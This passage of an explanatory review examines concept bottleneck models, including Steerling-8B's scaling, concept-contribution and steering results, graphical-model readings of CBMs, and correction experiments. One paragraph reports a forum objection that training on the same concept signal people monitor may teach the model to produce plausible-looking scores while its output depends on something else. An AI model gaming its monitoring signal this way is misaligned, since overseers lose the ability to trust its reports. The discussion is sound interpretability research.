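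Early in training, the predicted known scores are unreliable. If the output layer used them from the start, the language loss could also cause leakage. Training therefore replaces them with the true labels, always at first and half the time from the midpoint of the main run onwards. Koh and colleagues' independent training uses the true labels throughout.

This substitution strongly affects what the concepts mean. Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens whose logits each concept's vector raises most and had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well they match the concept's name. In small trial models, the average rating reached about 3.7 when half the scores remained true labels, but levelled off near 2.6 when training phased the labels out completely. This is probably because inserting the true label for "baking" makes the baking vector useful for predicting words in texts about baking.

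Training also randomly sets parts of the residual to zero, so the output layer has to work without them. This pushes the transformer towards hidden states that the concepts can reproduce. These pressures act only during training.

### The scaling study

Guide Labs had described the cost of this design as "a fixed tax" in Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. To measure it, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. The transformers ranged from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. For each compute budget, they estimated the best loss *L* that a family could reach, then fitted the curve

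L = a · C^α,

where *C* is the amount of computation. The more negative α is, the faster the loss falls. They also fitted a second formula to estimate the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The table gives 90 per cent intervals for the floor in brackets.

| Family | α without concepts | α with concepts | Floor without concepts | Floor with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
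| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept module shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount and that its performance penalty does not grow with scale. But a fixed shift in the exponent means that the gap in loss changes with scale. Taken at face value, these exponents mean that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the concept models' loss by an extra 2 per cent for left-to-right models and 4 per cent for diffusion models. The concept models would eventually overtake the unrestricted ones, and their lower loss floors suggest the same.

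Madsen and colleagues do not believe the curve is that steep. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it makes up about 89 per cent of the smallest one and only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that disappears with size, which makes the improvement look faster than it is. The floors are also too uncertain to support a conclusion, since the one for diffusion models with concepts could lie anywhere between 0.14 and 2.47.

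The difference in loss between models with and without concepts at equal compute would most directly measure how much the constraint hurts performance. Madsen and colleagues plot the losses of all four families but do not give this difference as a number. The compute budgets for the two kinds of model overlap only over about a tenfold range. The "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's summary appear to depend on Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the study and has no unrestricted counterpart. The second formula, fitted to the small models, predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual loss of 2.72.

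Comparisons with other companies' models are less controlled, because those models differ in both training data and compute. On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Six open models of similar size, trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8, so Steerling-8B's score was about 10 per cent lower than theirs. It scored higher than Llama 2 (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but well below OLMo 2 (67.3). After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6 per cent on a set of six tests, about a quarter lower than the 45.4 averaged by five of these peers. Neither gap isolates the effect of the concept module.

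### Do larger models become easier to understand?

All four measures of interpretability in Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) improved with compute. The paper reports that larger models separate concepts more cleanly, while more training data brings the concepts closer to human meanings. The result is encouraging because many people expect the opposite, but its significance depends on what the measures capture.

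Steerling-8B's low concept loss, 0.002, doesn't show how well the model recognises concepts. The loss is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk of text. When Guide Labs checked its labelling network on 597,000 chunks, it scored 4.93 million predicted labels, or about eight per chunk. A model that gave every concept the same probability, about 8 in 33,732, whatever the text, would have a loss of roughly 0.0023, which also rounds to 0.002.

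### How much goes through the named concepts?

The measure that bears most directly on this question is called concept contribution:

(|k · W_y| + |u · W_y|) / (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y| + |ε · W_y|).

Steerling-8B's average was 0.876 before instruction tuning. The formula counts known and unknown concepts together, so this figure does not measure how much named concepts alone contribute to the model's output. In the baking example, the contribution is 3.35 out of 4, or 0.84, but the only named concept supplied 45 per cent of the logit. Madsen and colleagues do not report the known share separately, and the release post's figure of over 84 per cent also covers the whole concept module.

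Steerling-8B compresses its unknown-concept vectors to save memory. In the developers' trial models, storing these vectors in full raised concept contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90, while the match between known concepts and their names stayed the same. Changing how the unknown concepts are stored can therefore raise the score considerably without making the named concepts more meaningful.

Because it uses absolute values, the concept contribution can also be high when the concepts' effects cancel out. Suppose the known concepts add 3 to a logit, the unknown concepts subtract 3 and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution is 6/7, or 0.86, even though the whole logit equals the residual's contribution.

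Madsen and colleagues also tested a stricter design. In trial models with about 1.5 billion parameters, they removed the residual, so the output layer received only *k* + *u*. Concept contribution rose to 1 by definition, but the loss was much worse from the start and never recovered. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four continuations, fell from about 36 to 31 per cent; guessing would give 25 per cent. They kept the residual because they judged the drop in performance too large. Even the stricter design would not have been a bottleneck of human concepts, because three quarters of its concepts had no names.

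### Entangled concepts and weak steering

In the last third of the main training run, the independence loss rose sharply, a sign that known and unknown concepts had begun to carry the same information. This overlap makes the split between *k* and *u* partly arbitrary, because the same word could be attributed to either. Madsen and colleagues trace the rise to two schedules that coincided. By then, training was hiding most of the tokens in each text, and the output layer was relying more on the model's own concept predictions and less on true ones. The heavy hiding also hurt the model's knowledge, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell by about a quarter from its peak.

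Steering was also unreliable. To steer the model towards a concept, a user adds its vector to the hidden states in the transformer's later layers. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 concepts. A language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for quality and for how strongly it expressed the concept, and they combined the two averages in a harmonic mean. For comparison, they put the concept's name and description in the prompt. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active, however strongly their vectors were added.

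They attributed this to the model never having been trained with added vectors, and tried to repair both faults in a further run of 150 billion tokens. This run hid tokens at a uniformly varying rate, phased out the true concept labels, penalised correlation between the known concepts and the residual, and dropped parts of the residual more often. Four short phases then trained the model to respond to steering. These phases added a concept's vector at tokens that express the concept, and rewarded the model for giving that concept a high score and producing words typical of it.

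| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after the main run | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Name in the prompt, after the main run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the repair run | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering improved, but its combined score only matched what a prompt had achieved before the repairs. The repair run also raised the MMLU score from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent.

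The repair of the entanglement did not last. It lowered the independence loss from 1.91 to 1.55, but the loss rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may behave differently in conversations, where a question and its answer often express different concepts, but they are not sure of the cause. The other measures held steady or improved slightly. The independence loss detects only linear dependence, so, like concept whitening, it misses nonlinear dependence.

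### Do the concepts drive the words?

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that Guide Labs used "The Most Forbidden Technique", AI safety researchers' term for training a model on the same signal that people use to monitor it. Here, training rewards concept scores for matching labels, so the model may learn to produce scores that look right while its output depends on something else.

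Guide Labs' main evidence against this is that changing a concept changes the text the model produces. Its *Steering Interpretable Language Models* shows that steering can turn the response to a general prompt towards a chosen subject, keep the model off a subject it would otherwise mention, and combine several concepts at once. Madsen and colleagues also argue that each concept's vector is part of the computation that produces the output, unlike a direction that a researcher extracts from a finished network.

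The effect of changing a concept score depends on whether the model recomputes the residual. Suppose a user sets "baking" to 0 in the earlier example. If the residual keeps its old value, the logit of "flour" falls from 4 to 2.2. But if the model recomputes the residual as *h* − *k* − *u*, the residual gains what "baking" lost, and the logit stays at 4. The exact split therefore isn't enough to answer the objection.

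Steering is better evidence because it changes the hidden state. The most useful results come from before the repair run. That run rewarded the model for producing a concept's typical words whenever someone added its vector, so successful steering afterwards shows less about ordinary predictions. Before that run, adding a concept's vector raised the average concept score from 0.03 to 1.07, and the words the vectors favoured matched the concepts' names fairly well, with an average rating of 3.73 out of 5. Many known concepts therefore push the text towards what their names describe.

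Steering also shows only what happens when someone adds a large amount of a concept, not whether the concept was responsible for the words the model would have written without steering. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, added together, steered towards an unrelated one. He did not test Steerling-8B, whose last step is linear, but its steering vectors pass through non-linear layers before they reach the concept module.

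Suppressing a concept also takes more than subtracting its vector. Removing the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" lowered the logits of words about publishing but raised those of unrelated words that the vector had been keeping low, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Guide Labs therefore subtracts only the vector's positive effects on the logits. This works better, but the result is no longer what the model would have computed without the concept.

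As in a CBM, the concepts explain only the final step, not the 32 transformer layers below it. If the model answers an arithmetic question, the concept list may include "arithmetic", but those layers have already done the calculation. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the entire model understandable.

The published tests of Steerling-8B's concepts seem to come from Guide Labs itself. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes an outsider running the model on a small local computer, but it doesn't check whether the model's explanations are right. Reporting the known share separately would be an easy first step. A stronger test would be to train two small models, one with the real concept labels and one with the labels shuffled among the texts. If both had a concept contribution near 0.88, that number would not be evidence that the model uses human concepts.

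## Is the result a neural network or a graphical model?

People usually read concept scores as probabilities, so a CBM seems to fit the description "graphical model" as well as it fits "neural network".

### Variables, factors, independences and queries

A graphical model consists of variables and factors. Each factor is a function of a few of the variables, and multiplying the factors together gives the probability of any combination of values. A Bayesian network is a graphical model drawn with arrows, where a variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Each variable has one factor, which gives its probability for each setting of its parents. Missing arrows represent independences. Once the values of a variable's parents are known, anything further upstream gives no more information about it. A query is a request for the probability of some variables given the values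 of others.

In the tomato example, arrows run from the photograph *x* to red, round and striped, and from these three concepts to the answer *y*. The probability of a particular set of concept values *c* together with an answer is then

p(c, y | x) = p(y | c) · Πᵢ p(cᵢ | x).

The concept encoder supplies the factors p(cᵢ | x) and the label predictor supplies p(y | c). The bottleneck means that the graph has no arrow from the photograph to the answer. There are also no arrows between the concepts, so given the photograph, learning that the object is red should not change the probability that it has stripes.

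Lampert and colleagues drew their 2009 animal classifiers as graphs of this kind, in two versions. In the direct version, arrows run from the image to the attributes, then to the animals. Each animal has one fixed list of attributes, so its score is mainly the product of the probabilities that each attribute matches the list. If an image has a probability of 0.9 for stripes and 0.1 for living in water, "zebra" gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and "whale" gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, before an adjustment for how common each attribute is. In the indirect version, arrows run from the image to the familiar animals, then to the attributes, then to the new animals. An image then gets a high score for stripes because it looks like a tiger. Saralajew and colleagues' experiments suggest that CBMs for birds often work in a similar way, recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes, although diagrams of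 CBMs show the direct version.

The factors in 2009 came from support vector machines, the standard classifiers of the time. Koh and colleagues' bird model has the same arrows as the direct version, but its concept probabilities come from Inception-v3. The two descriptions are compatible because "neural network" describes how a computer calculates each set of numbers from the previous one, while "graphical model" describes what the numbers stand for and which depend on which.

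### Two answers from the same scores

The descriptions can still lead to different answers. For the photograph with scores of 0.9 for red, 0.8 for round and 0.7 for striped, the tomato model's forward pass gave a probability of 0.23. In a forward pass, a network computes each layer once, in order, so the label predictor simply receives the three scores. The graphical model gives the answer as a sum over every possible set of concept values:

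p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) · Πᵢ p(cᵢ | x).

Three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations.

| Red | Round | Striped | Probability of the combination | P(tomato) for it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.504 | 0.182 | 0.092 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.216 | 0.818 | 0.177 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| yes | no | no | 0.054 | 0.378 | 0.020 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.002 |
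| no | yes | no | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.009 |
| no | no | yes | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| no | no | no | 0.006 | 0.076 | 0.000 |

The products add up to 0.30. More than half of this comes from the second row, because there is a 22 per cent chance that the object is red, round and plain, and such an object is very probably a tomato. The forward pass computes the answer for a single in-between object that is nine tenths red and seven tenths striped, so it doesn't treat that case separately. The two methods agree when every score is 0 or 1, or when the label predictor's output is a weighted sum without a sigmoid.

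The right calculation depends on what a score means. If 0.7 is the probability that the object has stripes, the rules of probability require the sum. If it means that the stripes are faint, there is no unknown yes-or-no fact to average over, and the forward pass makes sense. Most CBMs learn from yes-or-no labels, which favours reading the scores as probabilities, but they still use the forward pass.

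The sum also restricts leakage. In the earlier fruit example, the label predictor separated tomatoes, with a red score of 0.99, from cherries, with a score of 0.75, because it had a steep weight of 50. Summing over "red" and "not red" with the same label predictor gives "tomato" a probability of 0.99 for the tomato and 0.75 for the cherry. The model would classify both as tomatoes, as it should if its only information is that both are red.

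A graphical model can also answer queries in other directions. Suppose we tell the model that the object is a tomato. The four striped rows contribute 0.097 of the total of 0.304, so the probability of stripes drops from 0.7 to 0.32. A forward pass runs only from photograph to answer, so it cannot use this information.

With the 112 bird concepts, the sum would have about 5 × 10³³ terms. The usual substitute is an average over random hard values, as in the hard CBM in Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues' *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

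### Independence by design and in fact

In a strict CBM, the predicted answer depends on the photograph only through the concept scores. This follows from the network's wiring and would hold even for a network trained on meaningless concepts. But the missing arrow also implies that the true answer is independent of the photograph given the true concepts, meaning that the concepts are complete. No wiring can guarantee that, as the striped beach ball and bauble showed.

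*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Weixin Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes this condition and calls the assumption mild. Its example is traffic signs, where shape, colour and symbol determine which sign it is. But people designed traffic signs to be identifiable from a few visible properties, which is not true of bird species. With labels for individual photographs, the 112 bird attributes identified only 37.5 per cent of the species.

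Weixin Chen and colleagues also assume that the attributes are independent given the image, because a picture shows each one completely. That is plausible for a sharp picture. But if a bird is either all yellow or all brown and the picture is blurred, an encoder might reasonably assign a probability of one half to a yellow breast and one half to a yellow belly. Treating these attributes as independent, the model then assigns a probability of one quarter to a yellow breast with a brown belly, even though the bird is all one color.

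Researchers disagree even about which graph an ordinary CBM has. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* draws the unit in the concept layer and the concept as separate variables, with arrows from the unit to both the concept and the answer. No path leads from the concept back to the unit, so the graph does not determine what value the unit should take when a person corrects the concept. This graph suits models that pass logits to the label predictor. For those models, Koh and colleagues therefore had to choose replacement values, and they used the 5th and 95th percentiles.

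### When correcting one concept updates the others

In an ordinary CBM, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, but a user who tells the model that a bird is mainly yellow would expect the probability of a yellow crown to rise too. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024), which gives this example, connects the concepts so that correcting one also updates the others. The network predicts an average logit for each concept and a covariance for each pair, which measures how strongly the two logits vary together. The averages and covariances define a normal distribution over all the logits. To predict a label, the model draws samples from this distribution, turns the logits into yes-or-no values and averages the label predictor's outputs over the samples.

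When a person corrects concept *i*, a standard formula for the normal distribution gives the new average for any other concept *j*:

new μⱼ = μⱼ + (Σⱼᵢ / Σᵢᵢ) · (ηᵢ − μᵢ).

Here μ is an average logit, Σⱼᵢ is the covariance of the two concepts, Σᵢᵢ is the variance of the corrected one and ηᵢ is its corrected logit. Suppose the tomato model also has a concept "plain-coloured" with a score of 0.3, or a logit of −0.85, while "striped" has a score of 0.7, or a logit of 0.85. Both variances are 1, and the covariance is −0.8 because striped things are rarely plain. When a person corrects "striped" to absent, the model sets the logit for "striped" to −2.20, a change of −3.05. The logit for "plain-coloured" therefore rises by 0.8 × 3.05 = 2.44 to 1.59, which is a probability of 0.83.

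Koh and colleagues' percentiles can move a corrected logit in the wrong direction. If the model already has a logit of −5 for stripes and the 5th percentile is −4, entering "absent" raises the logit to −4, and every correlated concept also moves in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead look for the corrected value within a range that is plausible under the model, and allow changes only in the direction of the correction. During training, they also penalise entries in the inverse of the covariance matrix. A zero entry in the inverse means that two logits are independent given all the others, so the penalty removes connections from the graph.

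Hoffmann and colleagues get the same behaviour with less computation by freezing a finished CBM and training only an added part that predicts the covariances. Their results on the bird photographs also cover the original method. The fourth column summarises species accuracy as true concept values replace more of the predictions, and its best possible value is 1.

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy | Accuracy under correction | Training time (seconds) |
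|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 67.4% | 94.9% | 0.955 | 7,204 |
| Stochastic CBM | 65.5% | 94.5% | 0.967 | 8,134 |
| Covariances added to a finished CBM | 68.4% | 94.9% | 0.968 | 740 |
| The same, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 94.9% | 0.970 | 14,084 |

The stochastic CBM is about two points less accurate before any correction, but it removes about a quarter of the CBM's shortfall under correction. Hoffmann and colleagues tested it only on this dataset, which probably overstates its benefit. Since every bird of a species has the same concept labels, correcting one attribute narrows down the species and so reveals many of the others. The correlations between attributes would be weaker if birds were labeled individually.

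*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the distribution to a side channel of unnamed variables. When a person corrects "red", the model also updates any unnamed variables correlated with it. In an ordinary side channel, those variables would keep their old values and could cancel out the correction.

### Energies in place of arrows

Some graphical models have no arrows, only factors that measure how well certain values fit together. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, use neural networks as such factors. One network scores how well an answer fits the image, another how well each concept fits the image, and a third how well the concepts and the answer fit each other. The scores are called energies, and a low energy means a good fit. With *E* as the weighted sum of all three,

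p(c, y | x) = e^−E(x, c, y) / Σ e^−E(x, c′, y′),

where the sum runs over all combinations of concepts and answers.

Suppose a photograph shows a bird whose breast and belly may each be yellow or brown, ignoring the species. If the energy is 0.5 when both are brown, 1 when both are yellow and 3 when they differ, the probability of a yellow belly is 0.39. If a person reports that the breast is yellow, only two combinations remain, with energies of 1 and 3, and the probability rises to 0.88.

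To make a prediction, the program keeps the networks fixed and adjusts the concept and answer values step by step to minimize the energy. Xu and colleagues compared its results with those of other models that used the same image network. "All concepts" is the share of images for which a model got every concept right.

| Model | Birds: all concepts | Birds: species | Faces: all concepts | Faces: class | Animals: all concepts | Animals: class |
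|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 36.4% | 75.9% | 38.1% | 24.6% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| CEM | 39.6% | 79.6% | 45.7% | 33.0% | 79.6% | 90.8% |
| Energy-based CBM | 71.3% | 81.2% | 47.8% | 34.3% | 85.4% | 91.2% |

The share of bird pictures with all 112 concepts right rose from 36.4 to 71.3 per cent, although accuracy on single concepts rose only from 96.4 to 97.3 per cent. Xu and colleagues attribute the jump to interactions between concepts, but much of it may have a simpler explanation. The birds' concept labels are set by species, so a model that recognises the species and knows its attributes gets every concept right at once, and the energy-based model has a network that compares the image directly with each species. On the faces, where each picture has its own concept labels, the energy-based model got all the concepts right only two percentage points more often than the CEM.

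The direct comparison of image and answer is also a side channel. When Xu and colleagues replaced some predicted concepts with true ones, the remaining concepts improved more than in the other models, but the answers improved less than the CBM's and the CEM's. They explain that the other models have stricter bottlenecks, so correcting a few concepts affects the answer more.

### Causal arrows

Correlations do not distinguish causes from effects. In an ordinary CBM for lung cancer, arrows might run from both "smoker" and "cough" to the diagnosis, and a reader could conclude that treating the cough would lower the risk. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) arrange the concepts in a graph meant to follow real causes. The model computes each concept as a weighted sum of its parents, starting from the concepts that have no parents.

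A program first proposes the graph from statistical patterns in the data. The data alone often don't determine an arrow's direction, so in those cases a language model with access to relevant documents is run ten times, and the majority answer sets the direction. De Felice and colleagues tested this method on data generated from known graphs. The table shows the number of wrong arrows, including missing ones.

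| Dataset | True arrows | Wrong in a CBM's graph | Wrong after the statistical search | Wrong after the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (cell signals) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (weather) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The learned graphs are much better than the CBM's, but the Hailfinder graph still has one wrong arrow for every three true ones. The correct graphs are standard teaching examples, so they may have been in the language model's training data.

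The model's accuracy was close to that of an unrestricted network on all nine datasets, but we can learn little about the graph from this. A neural network sets the weights in each sum anew for every input, and De Felice and colleagues prove that the model can approximate any function whatever the graph. When they removed some of the concepts from the lung-disease data, a linear CBM's accuracy fell from 71.2 to 56.0 per cent. Their model's accuracy fell only from 71.4 to 70.8 per cent, so the missing information must have come through the weights.

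An experiment by De Felice and colleagues shows both the use of causal arrows and their limits. They made up a hiring rule for photographs of faces, in which "attractive" affects "qualified" and "qualified" affects "should be hired". They then fixed the value of "qualified" and measured how much "attractive" still affected hiring. The effect was between 11.8 and 21.9 percentage points in the ordinary and stochastic CBMs, and 0.0 in the causal model, where the only path from "attractive" to hiring runs through "qualified". But the test changed only the concept "attractive", not the photograph. The weights for "should be hired" still come from the photograph, so the person's looks could affect the decision without passing through either concept.

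Correcting a variable in this model affects only the variables downstream of it. If a doctor corrects "bronchitis" to present, the probability of breathlessness can change, but the probability that the patient smokes stays the same. De Felice and colleagues see this as an advantage over stochastic CBMs, because chance correlations can't alter unrelated concepts. Leaving the probability of smoking unchanged would be right if the doctor had caused the bronchitis, but she has only reported it. Since bronchitis is evidence of smoking, that probability should rise. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) separate the two cases in *Causal Concept Graph Models*. A ground-truth intervention replaces a prediction with the true value, whereas a do-intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts the arrows leading into it. But in their model, too, both kinds affect only downstream variables.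 A full graphical model would treat a reported fact as evidence and also update the probabilities of its causes.

### Circuits that compute the exact sum

Weixin Chen and colleagues keep the sum over all concept combinations but replace the label predictor with a probabilistic circuit. This is a network whose units only multiply or form weighted sums, arranged so that its output is the joint probability of the attributes and the answer. Suppose a circuit for traffic signs has three rules: red octagonal signs mean "stop" (weight 0.5), red circular signs mean "no entry" (0.3), and blue circular signs mean "keep right" (0.2). To find the probability that a circular sign means "no entry", the program runs the circuit once for circular "no entry" signs of any colour, which gives 0.3, and once for circular signs of any colour and meaning, which gives 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives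 0.6. Any such query takes at most two passes, however many combinations it covers.

Each attribute, such as colour, has several possible values whose probabilities add up to 1. Correcting a sign's colour to red therefore sets the probability of every other colour to 0. The model also outputs the combination of attributes that contributed most to an answer. For the tomato, that would be red, round and plain, although the most likely combination given the photograph includes stripes.

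If the two independence assumptions hold, the overall error has a limit:

error of the whole ≤ Σₖ (error of attribute k) + 2 · (error of the circuit).

Error here means the average distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If four attributes each have an error of 0.01 and the circuit has an error of 0.02, the combined model's error is at most 0.08. A developer can therefore see which part to improve. The limit does not apply if the attributes leave out something that matters for the answer.

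Weixin Chen and colleagues built one version of the circuit from data and another from rules that people had written. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Sum of two digits | Traffic signs | Faces | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 99.1 | 99.9 | 37.0 | 93.4 |
| CBM | 98.6 | 99.8 | 16.6 | 82.3 |
| CEM | 98.7 | 99.7 | 25.2 | 85.1 |
| Circuit learned from data | 99.2 | 99.9 | 33.7 | 87.3 |
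| Circuit from written rules | 99.2 | 99.9 | 31.7 | 68.5 |

The circuits lose no accuracy on digits and signs, where the attributes determine the answer. They beat the CBM on faces, probably partly because of how the task was made. Most of its classes merge two unrelated combinations of features, which a circuit can represent easily but a single weighted sum usually can't. On the animals, the better circuit and the unrestricted network are six points apart, and the written rules did far worse than the learned ones.

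The final stage of training adjusts the whole system to improve the answers. As in a jointly trained CBM, this can make the attribute probabilities represent the intended attributes less accurately, and computing the sum exactly does not correct that.

### Interpretability as a Markovian property

In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025), Pietro Barbiero, who co-wrote several of these papers, tries with Marra and other colleagues to explain why such a structure helps people. They call a system interpretable to a user who can interact with it and correctly predict what it will do. In their example, Donald Duck has lost the manual for his thermostat. When he turns the wheel to 6, the display shows 1 and the room gets too hot. When he turns it to 4, the display shows 2 and the room is comfortable. He learns to translate wheel positions into degrees of heat and can then predict his comfort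 without knowing how the thermostat works. Formally, translating the inputs into his terms and reasoning from there must give the same result as running the machine and translating its output.

Checking this for every possible input is hopeless. An image of 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ versions. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* therefore treats interpretability as a Markovian property, meaning that a person can understand one step of a calculation from its immediate inputs without tracing everything before it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) give a precise condition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. An answer Y is conditionally interpretable given the concepts C if

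I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0 for every input Xⱼ outside C,

so that the inputs add no information once the concepts are given. In the tomato example, a person then needs to check only the eight rows of the table instead of every possible photograph.

This explains well why a short list of concepts helps, but the condition is easy to meet. In a simple layered network, the activations of any one layer also contain everything that the later layers use. The condition is useful only if the variables mean something to the user, so Barbiero and colleagues require a sound translation, in which a name refers to the same objects before and after translation. They accept that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a user who can follow it. Size also matters. A table for 112 yes-or-no concepts would need 5 × 10³³ rows, so they recommend that each step use only a few concepts.

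The same group develops PyC (PyTorch Concepts), a software library in which a developer describes a concept model as a graph. Its guide, *Interpretable Probabilistic Graphical Models*, builds a CBM from an input variable, concept variables and an answer variable, with a small neural network supplying each conditional probability. An "inference engine" then answers queries. The ordinary forward pass is one such engine, and others draw random samples or use other approximations. For the tomato model, the forward pass would give 0.23, while the average over enough samples would approach 0.30, with the same variables and weights. PyC so far supports only factors with arrows, so it can't directly represent the energies in Xu and colleagues' model.

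### What a graph can fail to explain

Every neural network is a graphical model on these terms if each layer is drawn as one variable whose factor puts all the probability on the value the layer computes, as PyC does for unnamed internal layers. This gives a valid Bayesian network, but it explains nothing, because a graph is informative only if it rules something out. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show one way to do this in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. A developer specifies which concepts may influence which other concepts and answers, and the program removes every connection in the network that the graph does not allow. Anyone can verify in the network's weights that these connections are missing. In their clothing example, the class "T-shirt" depends directly on only one concept, "tops".

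The concept encoder is a harder problem because it stays opaque however the graph is drawn. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) try to reduce its role in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*. In their model, a neural network predicts a few concepts directly, and readable rules such as "C₃ if C₀ and not C₁" produce the rest. The model is still partly opaque, because a neural network also chooses which rule to apply. The exact sum over the concepts in a rule would take too long to compute, so they round each concept to yes or no.

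The graph may also be wrong about the world even when it describes the model correctly. In an example from Dominici et al., a model infers smoking from lung cancer and a heart attack from smoking. The model may predict heart attacks well, and its graph correctly shows how, but in reality smoking causes lung cancer, not the reverse. Dominici et al. and Debot et al. claim only to show a model's own reasoning, whereas De Felice et al. aim for the real causes. Readers need to know which of the two a paper offers before they draw conclusions from an arrow in its graph.

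### Checks for a given model

Calling a model "graphical" matters only if it behaves as the graph implies, which a developer can check with three tests. The first is to hold all the concept values fixed and change the photograph. If the answer changes, the photograph affects it by a path that bypasses the concepts, whether or not the graph shows that path. The second is to correct one concept and see whether related concepts change. The third is to compare the forward pass with an average over sampled concept values, which shows whether treating the model's scores as probabilities makes a difference. The models in this section differ on all three tests.

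| Model | How it computes the answer | What a correction can change besides the answer | Path around the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with graded scores | Forward pass | Nothing | No |
| Stochastic CBM | Average over samples | Any correlated concept | No |
| Energy-based CBM | Search for the lowest energy | Any concept | Yes, by comparing image and answer |
| Causally reliable CBM | Step by step along the arrows | Concepts downstream | Yes, through the weights |
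| Probabilistic circuit | Exact sum | Other values of the same attribute | No |

Two further checks need data. A developer can test whether the concepts are sufficient by training a classifier on the true concept values and seeing whether adding the photograph improves it. She can test whether the arrows between concepts matter by retraining the model with a deliberately wrong graph. If the retrained model is just as accurate, the original model's accuracy is no evidence for its graph.

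Koh and colleagues' bird model passes only the test for a path around the concepts, because it has no such path. Its label predictor takes logits, so the sum over concept combinations isn't defined until someone picks replacement values. Related attributes change together only when people correct them in groups, and the attributes determine the species only under the species-level labels. The model has the same graph as the 2009 animal classifier, but it works as a neural network with one labelled layer. It is much more reasonable to call the probabilistic circuit both a neural network and a graphical model.

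## Do people who inspect and correct the concepts do better?

A radiologist who corrects a CBM's concept scores improves its answer only if she reads the x-ray better than the model does and the model uses her corrections well. Most experiments test only the second condition. In them, a program rather than a person looks up the true value of a concept, replaces the model's score with it and recomputes the answer.

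### Corrections from an answer key

Koh and colleagues tested their 2020 models in this way. For the knee x-rays, they used separate data to set the order of the corrections. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error on the severity scale from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, the program corrected groups of related attributes in random order, and accuracy rose a lot only after several groups had been corrected. On both tasks, corrections worked best after independent training.

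Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, give figures for a jointly trained bird model whose label predictor takes probabilities.

| Share of concept groups corrected | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 71.0% | 80.4% | 90.4% | 95.4% | 97.3% | 98.0% |

Much of this rise comes from how the birds were labeled. All birds of a species share the same labels, so a program that enters all of them has practically told the model the answer. Koh and colleagues let their program correct only concepts visible in the photograph, but it still entered the value typical of the species. They call their bird results optimistic for this reason, and because a real expert would sometimes be wrong.

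The knee test is fairer, since radiologists graded each x-ray individually. Most of the true values came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, though they say only a study with people could show this.

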